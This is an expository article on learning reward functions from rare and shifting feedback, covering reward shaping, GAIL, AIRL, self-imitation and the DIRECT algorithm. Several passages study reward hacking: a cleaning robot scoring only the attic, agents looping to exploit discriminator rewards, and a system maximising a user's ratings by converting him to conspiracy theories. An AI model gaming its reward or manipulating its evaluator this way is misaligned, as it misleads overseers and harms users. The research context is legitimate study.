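# Learning Reward Functions from Sparse and Non-Stationary Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

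## Why rare and changing rewards are hard to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Research environments usually have a built-in reward, but Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in many real applications the reward is missing or hard to specify. Even where feedback exists, it may be rare, and what earns it may change while the agent is still learning. A common response is to train a second model to estimate the reward and let the agent learn from the estimates. An example on a very small board can show most of the reasons such a model is needed and most of the ways it can fail.

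### A board with one paying square

Picture a grid of nine by nine squares. The agent starts in the centre and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the top-left corner pays 1 and ends the attempt; no other move pays anything. One attempt, from the start until the goal or a limit on moves, is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing a move on each square is its policy. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

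G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The shortest route to the corner takes eight moves, so with γ = 0.9 it has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48. A route of twenty moves returns only 0.14. Training aims at a policy whose average return is as high as possible.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S (the squares), a set of actions A (the moves), a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

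If the limit is eight moves and the untrained agent picks each move at random, it reaches the corner only by picking four ups and four lefts. That happens in 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences, or about one episode in 936. If we round this to one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no reward in 1,000 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and it takes about 3,000 episodes to bring that chance down to 5%. Rewards become much rarer as the distance grows. On a board of 17 by 17 squares, with a limit of sixteen moves, the same random policy succeeds about once in 334,000 episodes.

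Until its first success, the agent gets no useful feedback. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, point out that all failed attempts have the same return, so an attempt that ended one square short of the goal looks no better than one that ended in the opposite corner. After a success, the agent still has to work out which of its moves contributed to it. How long the search takes depends partly on the agent's initial estimates. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate of future return for every action in every state. According to Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, an agent whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time if the environment is deterministic.

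### A zero and a blank

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives the usual definition of a sparse reward as one that is zero for most states and actions. The agent on the board still sees those zeros, and each one gives it a little information about where the goal isn't.

Feedback can also be sparse because the evaluator, the person or program that supplies it, judges only a few attempts and gives the agent no number for the rest. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this case from ordinary sparsity and writes the missing number as ⊥ rather than 0. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would have given stay the same. An agent that recorded the missing rewards as zeros would learn that everything it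 did unsupervised was worthless.

When successes are rare and the evaluator checks only some episodes, the two frequencies multiply. If a random policy succeeds once in 1,000 episodes and the evaluator looks at one episode in 100, the agent is rewarded for a success once per 100,000 episodes on average.

### Where the change comes from

In the examples so far, the goal stayed in one place. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) moved the goal between opposite corners every 300 episodes, on a board of the same size and again with a start in the centre. An ordinary Q-learning agent, whose rate of random exploration only decreased over time, needed 256 episodes on average to settle after the first change. After each of the next two changes, it did not settle before the goal moved again.

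A problem of this sort is a sequence of decision processes, one per episode:

Mₜ = ⟨S, A, P, Rₜ, γ⟩, t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here only the reward function, Rₜ, can change over time, although de la Rosa and colleagues let the available actions vary too. A change point is a moment when Rₜ changes. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* that an equivalent description keeps the rules fixed and adds a hidden variable to the state, in this case which corner currently gives the reward. This description makes it easier to see that the agent has to infer the hidden variable from the rewards it gets.

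A reward can change because the task changes, as when the goal moves, or because the evaluator's standard shifts while the task stays the same. The subscript doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models the second case with a "preference mode", an internal mood that determines which of several fixed reward functions a person is applying. The mode can switch as the other agents around a robot change their behavior.

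A reward can also change when neither the task nor the evaluator does. If the agent learns from a trained model of the reward, the same behaviour can earn a different reward each time that model is retrained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, because they had worked well with changing rewards. One of these methods also needed an adjusted bonus for random exploration. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmarks for learning from preferences, warns of the same problem.

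The remaining source of change is the agent's own behavior. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does one job a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers later rewards for both gaits. Non-stationarity is called active when the agent's actions cause it, as they do here, passive when outside factors cause it, and hybrid when both do. Suppose each run reduces all later rewards by 1%. Running still earns 25% more than walking on any given day, so an agent that assumes the decline has outside causes will run every day. By day 48, it will have earned less in total than a robot that had only ever walked.

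Active change, which the agent causes, can overlap with the other sources of change. An agent can alter its evaluator. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until the system shows him so many that he believes them and rates them highly. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in will convert him. The agent also partly shapes a retrained reward model, because the new training data come from the agent's recent behaviour. Even so, Khetarpal and colleagues found that the clear majority of experiments in continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, assumed passive change.

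### When a changed reward looks like bad luck

When rewards are both rare and changing, an agent is slow to notice a change because it gets so little feedback. It also can't reuse its few successes indefinitely, as it could with a fixed reward, because the same actions may no longer earn a reward.

An agent takes longer to detect a change in the reward when successes are rare, and this wait is called the detection delay. If a policy succeeds half the time, five failures in a row have a probability of about 3%, which gives the agent some reason to suspect a change. A policy that succeeds in one episode out of 20 would have to fail 59 times in a row before the probability dropped below 5%. If the evaluator judges one attempt in ten, those 59 judgements take about 590 attempts, and on the board with the swapping corners the goal would have moved back long before then. A change can also go undetected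 when rewards are frequent. When de la Rosa and colleagues lightened the traffic at a simulated road junction, their detector missed the change because the new rewards all lay within the range of earlier ones.

Old successes also become hard to use. Suppose the agent has recorded five, all ending in the top-left corner. Replaying them trains the agent to walk away from the new goal if the goal has moved, but discarding them wastes several thousand episodes of searching if it hasn't. An agent with 10,000 successes could drop the older half and lose little. After a change, a well-trained agent may even do worse than a beginner, because a policy that heads reliably for the top left never reaches the bottom-right corner, which a random policy finds about once in 936 episodes.

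### Filling in the missing reward

The older remedy for sparsity is reward shaping, in which a designer adds small rewards by hand for progress. Done carelessly, this backfires. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for riding towards its goal and received no penalty for riding away. More generally, bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how good the state is, and adds F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. On the board, Φ could be minus the number of moves to the corner. If terminal states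 have potential zero, the added rewards cancel over an episode to leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. The same policies are therefore optimal with or without shaping. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change to it has this guarantee without further assumptions about the process. But the guarantee doesn't cover how soon the agent finds an optimal policy. Wiewiora proved that in Q-learning this shaping has exactly the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ, and *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* reports that it leaves the expected policy gradient update unchanged and can make the updates noisier. The designer also has to know roughly where the goal is, and once the goal moves to the opposite corner, the old Φ steers the agent the wrong way.

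A learned reward replaces the designer's guess with a model fitted to the available feedback. The model gives a score even at steps where the true reward, the one people actually want maximised, is zero, and for attempts that no evaluator looked at. Christiano and colleagues' agents needed far more experience than anyone could watch, so they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They then trained a model to give the preferred clip the higher total reward, and the agent learned from the model's scores. The simulated robots needed 700 such comparisons, at three to five seconds each, and across the experiments people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On some tasks the agents did better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the human comparisons amounted to a better-shaped reward. Other methods fit the model to different evidence;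 a discriminator, for instance, is a classifier that learns to tell good reference behaviour from the current policy's.

Many of these methods train the learned reward and the policy during the same run, each on data that the other has shaped. Co-training here refers to this arrangement, not to the older semi-supervised method of the same name, in which two classifiers that see different features of the same examples label new examples for each other. There is some dispute over whether co-training helps. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators adapting to each other often entrench their shared blind spots.

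What both are worried about is reward hacking: scoring highly on the measured reward without doing what was wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate it with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms on the robot's reward, 1 to 0, and loses on the owner's, 1 to 2. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the pair ranks in opposite orders:

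J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is a policy's average return under each reward function. This is a demanding test. If the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, every pair fails it except for trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies or two rewards that rank all policies alike. It is also only a statement about what could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a pair to be hackable doesn't settle whether the policy that training produces will do harm. For hacking in progress, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for a measured reward that rises while independently assessed performance falls, and concedes that this misses exploits present from the start as well as those that raise the score and leave quality level.

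Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards as aids to learning rather than as the objective to maximise. Müller and Kudenko do this by training a model on a vision-language model's comparisons of pairs of images and using the trained model's output as the potential Φ. Wrong comparisons then slow learning but don't change which policies are optimal, even though Φ keeps changing during training. However, the agent must still receive the true reward when it succeeds. Where the only source of reward is an evaluator who judges a few attempts, the learned reward has to serve as the objective itself.

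When the goal moves, a reward model can fail even if it was fitted correctly. A model trained while the reward was in the top-left corner was accurate at the time. After the move, an agent that walks to the top left gets the maximum reward from the model but no actual reward, and the old and new reward functions are a hackable pair by the definition above. More feedback from before the change would only fit the model more closely to the old goal.

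## Using a classifier of past successes as a reward

If we have a few recordings of attempts that reached the corner, we can train a discriminator to tell recorded behaviour from the agent's own. The agent then receives a higher reward at each step the more its behaviour resembles the recordings. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use the recordings, instead trains the policy to pick the recorded move on each recorded square. A small mistake then takes the agent to a square that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. With the discriminator's reward, the agent can practise on unfamiliar squares and learn which moves lead back to recorded ones.

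### From classifier to reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard version, usually shortened to GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator, and an expert's demonstrations take the place of the real images. The discriminator D takes a state s and an action a and returns a number between 0 and 1. Here a high number means that the pair looks like reference behaviour; Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels. Training the discriminator raises the following quantity, and training the policy lowers it:

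E_ref[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E_ref is an average over the reference data, and E_policy is an average over the policy's own behaviour. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets the weight given to that randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one task.

The expert supplies nothing further once training starts. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and records what happens. The discriminator then takes a small step towards better distinguishing this data from the expert's. Finally, the policy takes a small step towards a higher return, with r = −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward at every time step.

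For any fixed policy there is a best discriminator. If a pair (s, a) makes up a share p_ref of the reference data and a share p_policy of the policy's, it contributes p_ref log D + p_policy log(1 − D) to the quantity above. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D = p_ref / (p_ref + p_policy)

With this D and λ set to zero, the quantity equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions minus a constant. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so a policy that lowers the quantity brings its mix of states and actions closer to the expert's.

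On simulated walking and running tasks, Ho and Ermon's agents almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert at every number of demonstrations tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reported in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that Ho and Ermon's method needed as few as 200 recorded expert steps but as many as 25 million practice steps by the agent.

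### A reward that changes as the policy improves

Suppose that at a single fork in a path, left turns make up 90% of the reference data and 50% of the untrained policy's choices. The best discriminator scores left at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and right at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, so the reward is 1.03 for a left turn and 0.18 for a right turn. The policy learns to turn left more often. Once it does so 90% of the time, both directions score 0.5 and have a reward of 0.69. If it overshoots to 98%, right scores 0.83, and the reward is 1.79 for right and 0.65 for left.

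The learned reward changes during training even though the task stays the same, because it measures what the current policy does too rarely compared with the reference. This is useful for steering that policy but of little use for anything else. At the end of successful training, the discriminator returns 0.5 everywhere, so a new agent could learn nothing from it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes GAIL's discriminator as unsuitable for use as a reward for this reason.

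Their own method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The policy's probability of choosing the action, π(a|s), is already known, so only f has to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). At the fork, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for right, whether the policy turns left 50% or 90% of the time. The reward still changes with the policy, and is zero for both directions when the policy matches the expert, but f remains higher for left. With more than one state, f is less stable because it also reflects differences in how often the expert and the policy visit each state. These differences disappear only when the policy matches the expert.

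At that point f equals the advantage of the expert's actions, meaning how much the value of each action exceeds the overall value of the state. An advantage depends on the layout of the training environment as well as on the goal, so Fu and colleagues split f in two. The terms in h have the form of the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues studied, with h as the potential. Since shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it is impossible to tell from demonstrations alone whether a reward includes it. Because the shaping has its own term, g can represent the true reward. Fu and colleagues proved that if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states satisfy a mild condition on how they connect, then g recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value of each state, each up to a constant.

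They tested this by learning g from a simulated four-legged robot and then disabling two of its legs. A new policy trained on g scored 130, against 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot. In a maze whose wall moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Fu and colleagues found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL for plain imitation in an unchanged environment. Their tests changed the robot's body or the maze wall but not the goal. If the goal moved, g would be as wrong as any other reward model fitted beforehand.

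### The agent's own best attempts as the reference

An agent without an expert can use its own lucky episodes. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, did this without any discriminator. Their agent stores each step of each finished episode along with G, the return it went on to collect from that step. It also keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it expects from each state. Training on stored steps then uses two losses:

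L_policy = −log π(a|s) · max(G − V(s), 0)

L_value = ½ · max(G − V(s), 0)²

If the stored return is higher than the estimate, the first loss makes the stored action more likely and the second raises the estimate. Otherwise both losses are zero and the step has no effect. On the board, an eight-move success has G = 0.48 at the start. When V for the starting square is 0.05, the first move of that episode gets a weight of 0.43, and the weight falls to zero as V rises to 0.48.

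The method worked well on games where rewards are rare. Adding it to an ordinary policy gradient method raised the median score over 49 Atari games from 96% to 139% of human level. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key before opening a door, it scored 2,500 points, while three methods that pay the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states scored at most 273. On Venture, the agent never found a positive reward, so it had nothing to imitate and scored zero. One of the bonus methods scored 1,400 on that game.

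Oh and colleagues justified the clipping by noting that, in a deterministic environment, any return the agent has achieved from a state is a lower bound on the best policy's return from that state. This bound holds only if the reward function stays fixed. When the goal moves, the agent starts failing and V falls, but the stored G stays at 0.48. The gap between G and V reopens, so the loss pushes the agent back towards the old corner. The agent also samples those steps more often, because the method picks stored steps in proportion to the gap.

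*Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) and *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (Gangwani, Liu and Peng, 2018) independently combined self-imitation with GAIL. Both keep an imitation buffer of the highest-return episodes so far and train a discriminator to distinguish these from the current policy's behaviour. The true reward now also determines which episodes enter the buffer. This only requires ranking whole episodes, so the reward can arrive as late as the final step.

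Oh and colleagues' earlier method applies its clipped losses only to stored states and actions, whereas a discriminator can score whatever the agent does next, including actions in states that no stored episode visited. The adversarial version also ranks episodes against each other instead of comparing them with V. Guo and colleagues found that it beat the clipped losses on most of their simulated robot tasks.

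The two adversarial methods differ mainly in how they mix the rewards. Guo and colleagues add the discriminator's reward to the true one:

r(s, a) − α log(1 − D(s, a))

with α between 0.02 and 1. Gangwani and colleagues take a weighted average of the two estimated returns, with a weight ν = 0.8 on the discriminator's. They report that ν = 1, which leaves the true reward no role except filling the buffer, worked equally well. When the true reward arrived only at the end of an episode, their humanoid scored 3,602, against 532 for the same policy gradient method without self-imitation. With a reward at every step it scored 3,339 against 4,149, so self-imitation cost it something there, although four of the six tasks still improved. Buffer size mattered to Guo and colleagues' agents. On a walking task, buffers of 500 and 5,000 steps both did poorly, the small one because it held too few examples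 and the large one because it let in worse episodes.

### When the classifier learns to reject successes

GAIL labels everything the policy does as a negative example. This is nearly right early in training, but once the policy often succeeds, the discriminator has to separate the expert's successes from the agent's, and camera images always contain some difference it can use. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes how the discriminator can at first use either features that matter to the task or features that don't, such as the background. As the agent improves, the task-relevant features stop separating the two sets of data, so the discriminator relies more and more on the irrelevant ones.

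Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, changed the labels. They treat the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture in which an unknown share η are successes. The average loss on such a mixture is η times the loss on successes plus (1 − η) times the loss on failures. The loss on failures therefore follows by subtraction, without anyone having to identify a failure:

L(D) = η E_ref[−log D] + max(−β, E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η E_ref[−log(1 − D)])

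The difference inside the maximum estimates the loss on failures, whose true value can't be negative, and β is a small allowance for sampling noise. Suppose η is 0.5 and the discriminator scores every demonstration 0.99 and every attempt by the agent 0.01. The difference is then 0.01 − 2.30 = −2.29, which is impossible for the true loss. The maximum keeps training from rewarding such a clean separation, though under GAIL's loss it would be near-perfect classification.

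Xu and Denil tested their method on a simulated robot arm with camera images. GAIL's discriminator began to reject expert demonstrations held back from its training, while theirs continued to accept all of them. The policy trained with their discriminator came close to the expert at lifting an object and beat GAIL by a wide margin at stacking blocks, though it did not reach the best possible performance at stacking. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was too low and as a success when η was too high. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same correction to previously collected data, also with η fixed at 0.5.

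Xu and Denil acknowledge that, strictly speaking, η should rise as the policy improves. The best discriminator under their loss is ηp_ref / p_policy, capped at 1. In the fork example, with η held at 0.5, the discriminator's output starts at 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and both become 0.5 once the policy matches the reference. The correction removes much of the incentive to find irrelevant differences, but the reward still drifts during training.

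Other remedies limit what information the discriminator can use. Xu and Denil randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images; without this, GAIL did not work on their lifting task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* constrains the discriminator to features relevant to the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) penalises features whose relationship to the label varies between subsets of the data, on the reasoning that a real cause of success should predict it in every subset.

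None of these methods uses attempts known to have failed, although failures far outnumber successes when rewards are rare. Xu and Denil proposed a loss that combines known successes, known failures and unlabelled attempts, but didn't test it. Language-model training can supply many known failures, because a program can often check the final answer. Known failures also make the reward steadier. If successful attempts turn left at the fork 90% of the time and failed ones 30%, a classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives left a score of 0.75 and right 0.13. Changes in the current policy don't affect these scores as long as the two sets of recordings stay the same.

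In *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight*, Dai, Liu and Bharath (2020) made failed attempts more useful by relabelling them with the goals they did reach. An attempt that missed the corner but ended on the middle square of the right-hand edge is a good demonstration of how to reach that square. Their agent imitates whole relabelled episodes, with a filter to exclude unhelpful ones, and did about as well as the leading methods of the time on several simulated robot tasks. Relabelling could also help when the goal moves, because the agent has already practised reaching other squares, though it would still have to find out where the new goal was.

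### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so extra steps never lower the total. Suppose the direct route to the corner takes 8 steps with a reward of 0.5 each, for a total of 4. Wandering for 100 steps with a reward of 0.05 each gives a total of 5. Wandering gets the higher total even though the discriminator scores every step correctly, at about 0.39 on the direct route and 0.05 on the wandering one. Discounting can reverse the result. With γ = 0.99, the direct route totals 3.9 and wandering totals 3.2.

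A discriminator's reward can favor a detour over the expert's route. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing gets no reward for the step back, but collects the reward for the opening step twice. With the best discriminator for that agent and γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route. The bicycle-riding agent that went in circles exploited the same kind of loophole.

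Other formulas have other biases:

| Reward | At D = 0.05 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.95 | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 | prolongs episodes |
| log D | −3.00 | −0.69 | −0.05 | ends episodes early |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | −2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | ends episodes early at the start of training, when D is low |

These biases can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. On a task where a one-legged robot must hop without falling, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, without using any demonstrations. Staying upright prolongs the episode, which adds to the constant reward, and on this task it also earns true reward. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence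 that the discriminator has learned anything.

The bias arises because these methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial final state, where the agent stays forever, and let the discriminator score it like any other state. If the expert finishes quickly, reaching this final state becomes valuable. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, the agent learned quickly with this change but failed completely without it, despite having 600 human demonstrations.

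### Stuck on an early success

Unlike an expert's demonstrations, an agent's best attempts so far may be poor. Oh and colleagues built a small grid with a key, a door and a treasure, and put two low-value apples near the start. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only the agent that combined self-imitation with a bonus for unfamiliar states consistently learned to collect everything. Self-imitation also got stuck on the Atari games James Bond and Star Gunner, after learning quickly at first. Using it less, or giving it less weight later in training, fixed the problem.

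Gangwani and colleagues saw this with a discriminator too. Their maze had a nearby region that gave 1 point per step and another, behind a wall, that gave 10. Eight agents trained separately filled their buffers with visits to the nearby region and stayed there. When eight agents trained together, with an extra term that pushed their policies apart, several found the better region. In a hopping task that rewarded forward movement only beyond a certain distance, the separately trained agents' buffers contained only episodes of standing still, which earned a small bonus for not falling over.

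A buffer of past successes can also include poor actions that succeeded by chance. If one slot machine pays out 50% of the time and another 60%, and an agent plays both equally, about 45% of its wins will come from the worse machine. A buffer that keeps only wins omits the losses that would help show which machine is better. Guo and colleagues accordingly note that most methods of this kind, including theirs, guarantee improvement only in deterministic environments.

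Once the goal moves, old successes can also keep new ones out of the buffer. DIRECT, an algorithm intended for rewards that shift, is built around the same buffer and discriminator. Suppose the buffer is full of eight-move walks to the top-left corner, each with a recorded return of 0.48, when the goal moves to the bottom right. If the agent's first success there takes 20 moves, its return is 0.14, too low to enter the buffer. The discriminator goes on rewarding each step towards the top left, and no later success at the new corner can outrank the old walks, because 0.48 is the highest possible return at either corner.

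## The DIRECT algorithm and its tests

DIRECT, short for discriminative reward co-training, uses the same kind of imitation buffer and discriminator as the adversarial self-imitation methods of 2018, but its discriminator also receives the return that each attempt earned. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *DIRECT* for tasks with sparse or shifting rewards. In their tests, it learned from delayed rewards where four other algorithms failed. Their evidence on shifting rewards is more limited because the task changed only once, the change was visible to the agent, and the agent then had up to a million further steps to learn the new task.

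### One round of training

DIRECT starts with an empty buffer and repeats six steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a fixed number of moves, called a rollout, and records each state, action and reward.
2. The algorithm adds up the discounted rewards of each attempt to get its return, G.
3. It puts the new steps into the buffer, each with the return of the attempt it came from, and keeps only the steps with the highest returns.
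4. It trains the discriminator D to tell a sample from the buffer from the latest rollout.
5. It computes a new reward, r*, for every step of the rollout.
6. It updates the policy to collect more of r*.

The new reward mixes the discriminator's score with the environment's own reward, r:

r* = χD(s, a, G) + (1 − χ)r

The weight χ (chi) lies between 0 and 1. Altmann and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. When χ = 0, DIRECT is the same as PPO. Because DIRECT changes only the reward, another learning algorithm could replace PPO.

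In step 3, every move in an attempt carries the same return. Oh and colleagues instead stored each move with the return that the agent collected from that point on. That would work badly in a buffer ranked by return, because the last move before the goal has no further penalties. It would outrank the moves that led to it, and the buffer would fill with last moves.

As in GAIL, the discriminator's scores shift as the policy improves, but in DIRECT the reference data change too. Suppose successful attempts supply half of the steps in the buffer but only a tenth of those in the latest rollout. The best discriminator then scores their steps at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 and the steps of failed attempts at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36. Later, when successful attempts supply all of the steps in the buffer and half of those in the rollout, their steps score 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and the steps of failed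 attempts score 0.

These examples assume that a high score means "resembles the buffer", but the objective that Altmann and colleagues print has the labels the other way round:

E_buffer[log(1 − D(s, a, G))] + E_policy[log D(s, a, G)] − λH(π)

The discriminator maximises this quantity and the policy minimises it. Maximising it would give the buffer's steps scores near 0 and the policy's steps scores near 1, as in Ho and Ermon's original labelling. The accompanying text reverses these labels, assigning 1 to the buffer and 0 to the policy. The text presumably describes the actual program, because r* rises with D, so the formula's labels would reward the agent for behaving unlike its best attempts. The rest of this section uses the text's labels.

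### Why the discriminator sees the return

GAIL copies an expert, whereas DIRECT is supposed to maximise a reward from the environment. Altmann and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the return as a third input, which adds no overhead because the buffer already stores it. They compare this to conditional generative networks, which receive a label with each image.

Adding the return as an input matters when good and bad attempts share some moves. Suppose two attempts both begin with a step down, but one reaches the goal and the other fails. A discriminator that receives only the state and the action has to give both first steps the same score. If it also receives the return, it can score the step from the successful attempt higher.

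Giving the discriminator the return can also counteract the bias towards long episodes, which DIRECT shares with GAIL when χ = 1 because D is never negative. If the agent wanders until time runs out, its return is very low, unlike any in a good buffer, so the discriminator can score every step of that episode close to zero.

Giving the discriminator the return as an input also carries a risk. If every attempt in the buffer has a high return and every recent attempt has a low one, the discriminator can separate them by return alone, without using states and actions. It would then give every step of an attempt the same score. The agent would learn whether the attempt was good, which the return already showed, but not which actions made it so.

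Altmann and colleagues offer some evidence that this didn't happen. A figure in their May 2023 workshop version shows the average learned reward for every move on every square of the training map. An agent that starts in the top-left corner and always takes the highest-scoring move reaches the target by the shortest route. However, they made the figure after training with a reward at every step, and its caption refers to the formula for the mixed reward r*, half of which came from the environment, so it's hard to tell how much of the pattern the discriminator had learned. An experiment with the return removed from the discriminator's inputs would have been more informative, but neither of the 2023 versions includes one.

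### Three settings

Altmann and colleagues chose the main settings in preliminary experiments. They used different values depending on whether the agent received its reward at every step (dense) or only at the end of an attempt (sparse):

| Setting | What it controls | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | Size of the buffer | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| ω | Discriminator updates per policy update | 2 | ½ |
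| χ | Weight of the discriminator's score in r* | 0.5 | 1 |

Altmann and colleagues describe κ in one place as a number of attempts. But their algorithm stores single steps, and they matched the buffer's size to the length of PPO's rollout, so 2,048 more likely refers to steps. That is enough for 256 successes of eight moves each. If a rollout contains 2,048 steps in all, the first one fills the buffer, and the discriminator compares the rollout with itself. It can begin to favour better attempts only after the second rollout, when the algorithm has discarded the worse half of the steps so far.

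The update ratio ω determines how quickly the discriminator learns relative to the policy. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert's data are good from the start, so a fast discriminator does little harm. DIRECT's buffer starts full of poor attempts and improves gradually, so a discriminator that converges too early will treat mediocre behaviour as expert behaviour and reward the agent for repeating it. The buffer improves sooner with dense rewards than with sparse ones, and Altmann and colleagues could update the discriminator four times as often relative to the policy when rewards were dense.

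The effect of χ depends on the size of the environment's rewards. In the tests, reaching the target earns 50 points. With χ = 0.5, the agent receives 25 of them, while the discriminator can add at most 0.5 per step, or 4 over an eight-move route, so the environment's reward dominates in the dense version. With χ = 1, the policy never receives the environment's reward directly, but that reward still determines which attempts stay in the buffer and reaches the discriminator through G.

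Altmann and colleagues regard training on the discriminator's score alone as the fundamental difference between DIRECT and the method of Guo and colleagues, who always added the score to the true reward. Training on the score alone wasn't new in 2023, because Gangwani and colleagues had done it five years earlier. DIRECT's more distinctive features are its use of the return as an input and its tests on altered maps.

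### Learning the first map

The maps come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Each map is a grid of 7 by 9 cells containing walls, open floor, patches of lava, a target and the agent, which can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the target adds 50 points to the return, touching lava subtracts 50, and either one ends the attempt. Every move subtracts 1 point, and an attempt that reaches neither ends after 100 moves with a return of −100. The best possible return on the training map is 42, which takes eight moves.

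In the dense version, the agent pays for each move as it makes it. In the sparse version, it receives zero until the attempt ends and then gets the whole total at once. Altmann and colleagues compared DIRECT with four other algorithms:

- PPO, on which DIRECT is built
- A2C, an older policy gradient method
- DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network
- SIL, the self-imitation method of Oh and colleagues

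They ran each algorithm eight times with different random seeds, for at most a million steps. To save computing time, they stopped a run early once its average return over 100 episodes reached 40.

With dense rewards, PPO found an optimal policy after about 200,000 steps on average and DIRECT after about 350,000. Altmann and colleagues attribute the delay to DIRECT's two-stage learning, in which the policy must produce good attempts before the discriminator can learn anything useful from them. A2C and SIL got stuck at a return of around −60, which means their agents walked into nearby lava. DQN only reached about −90.

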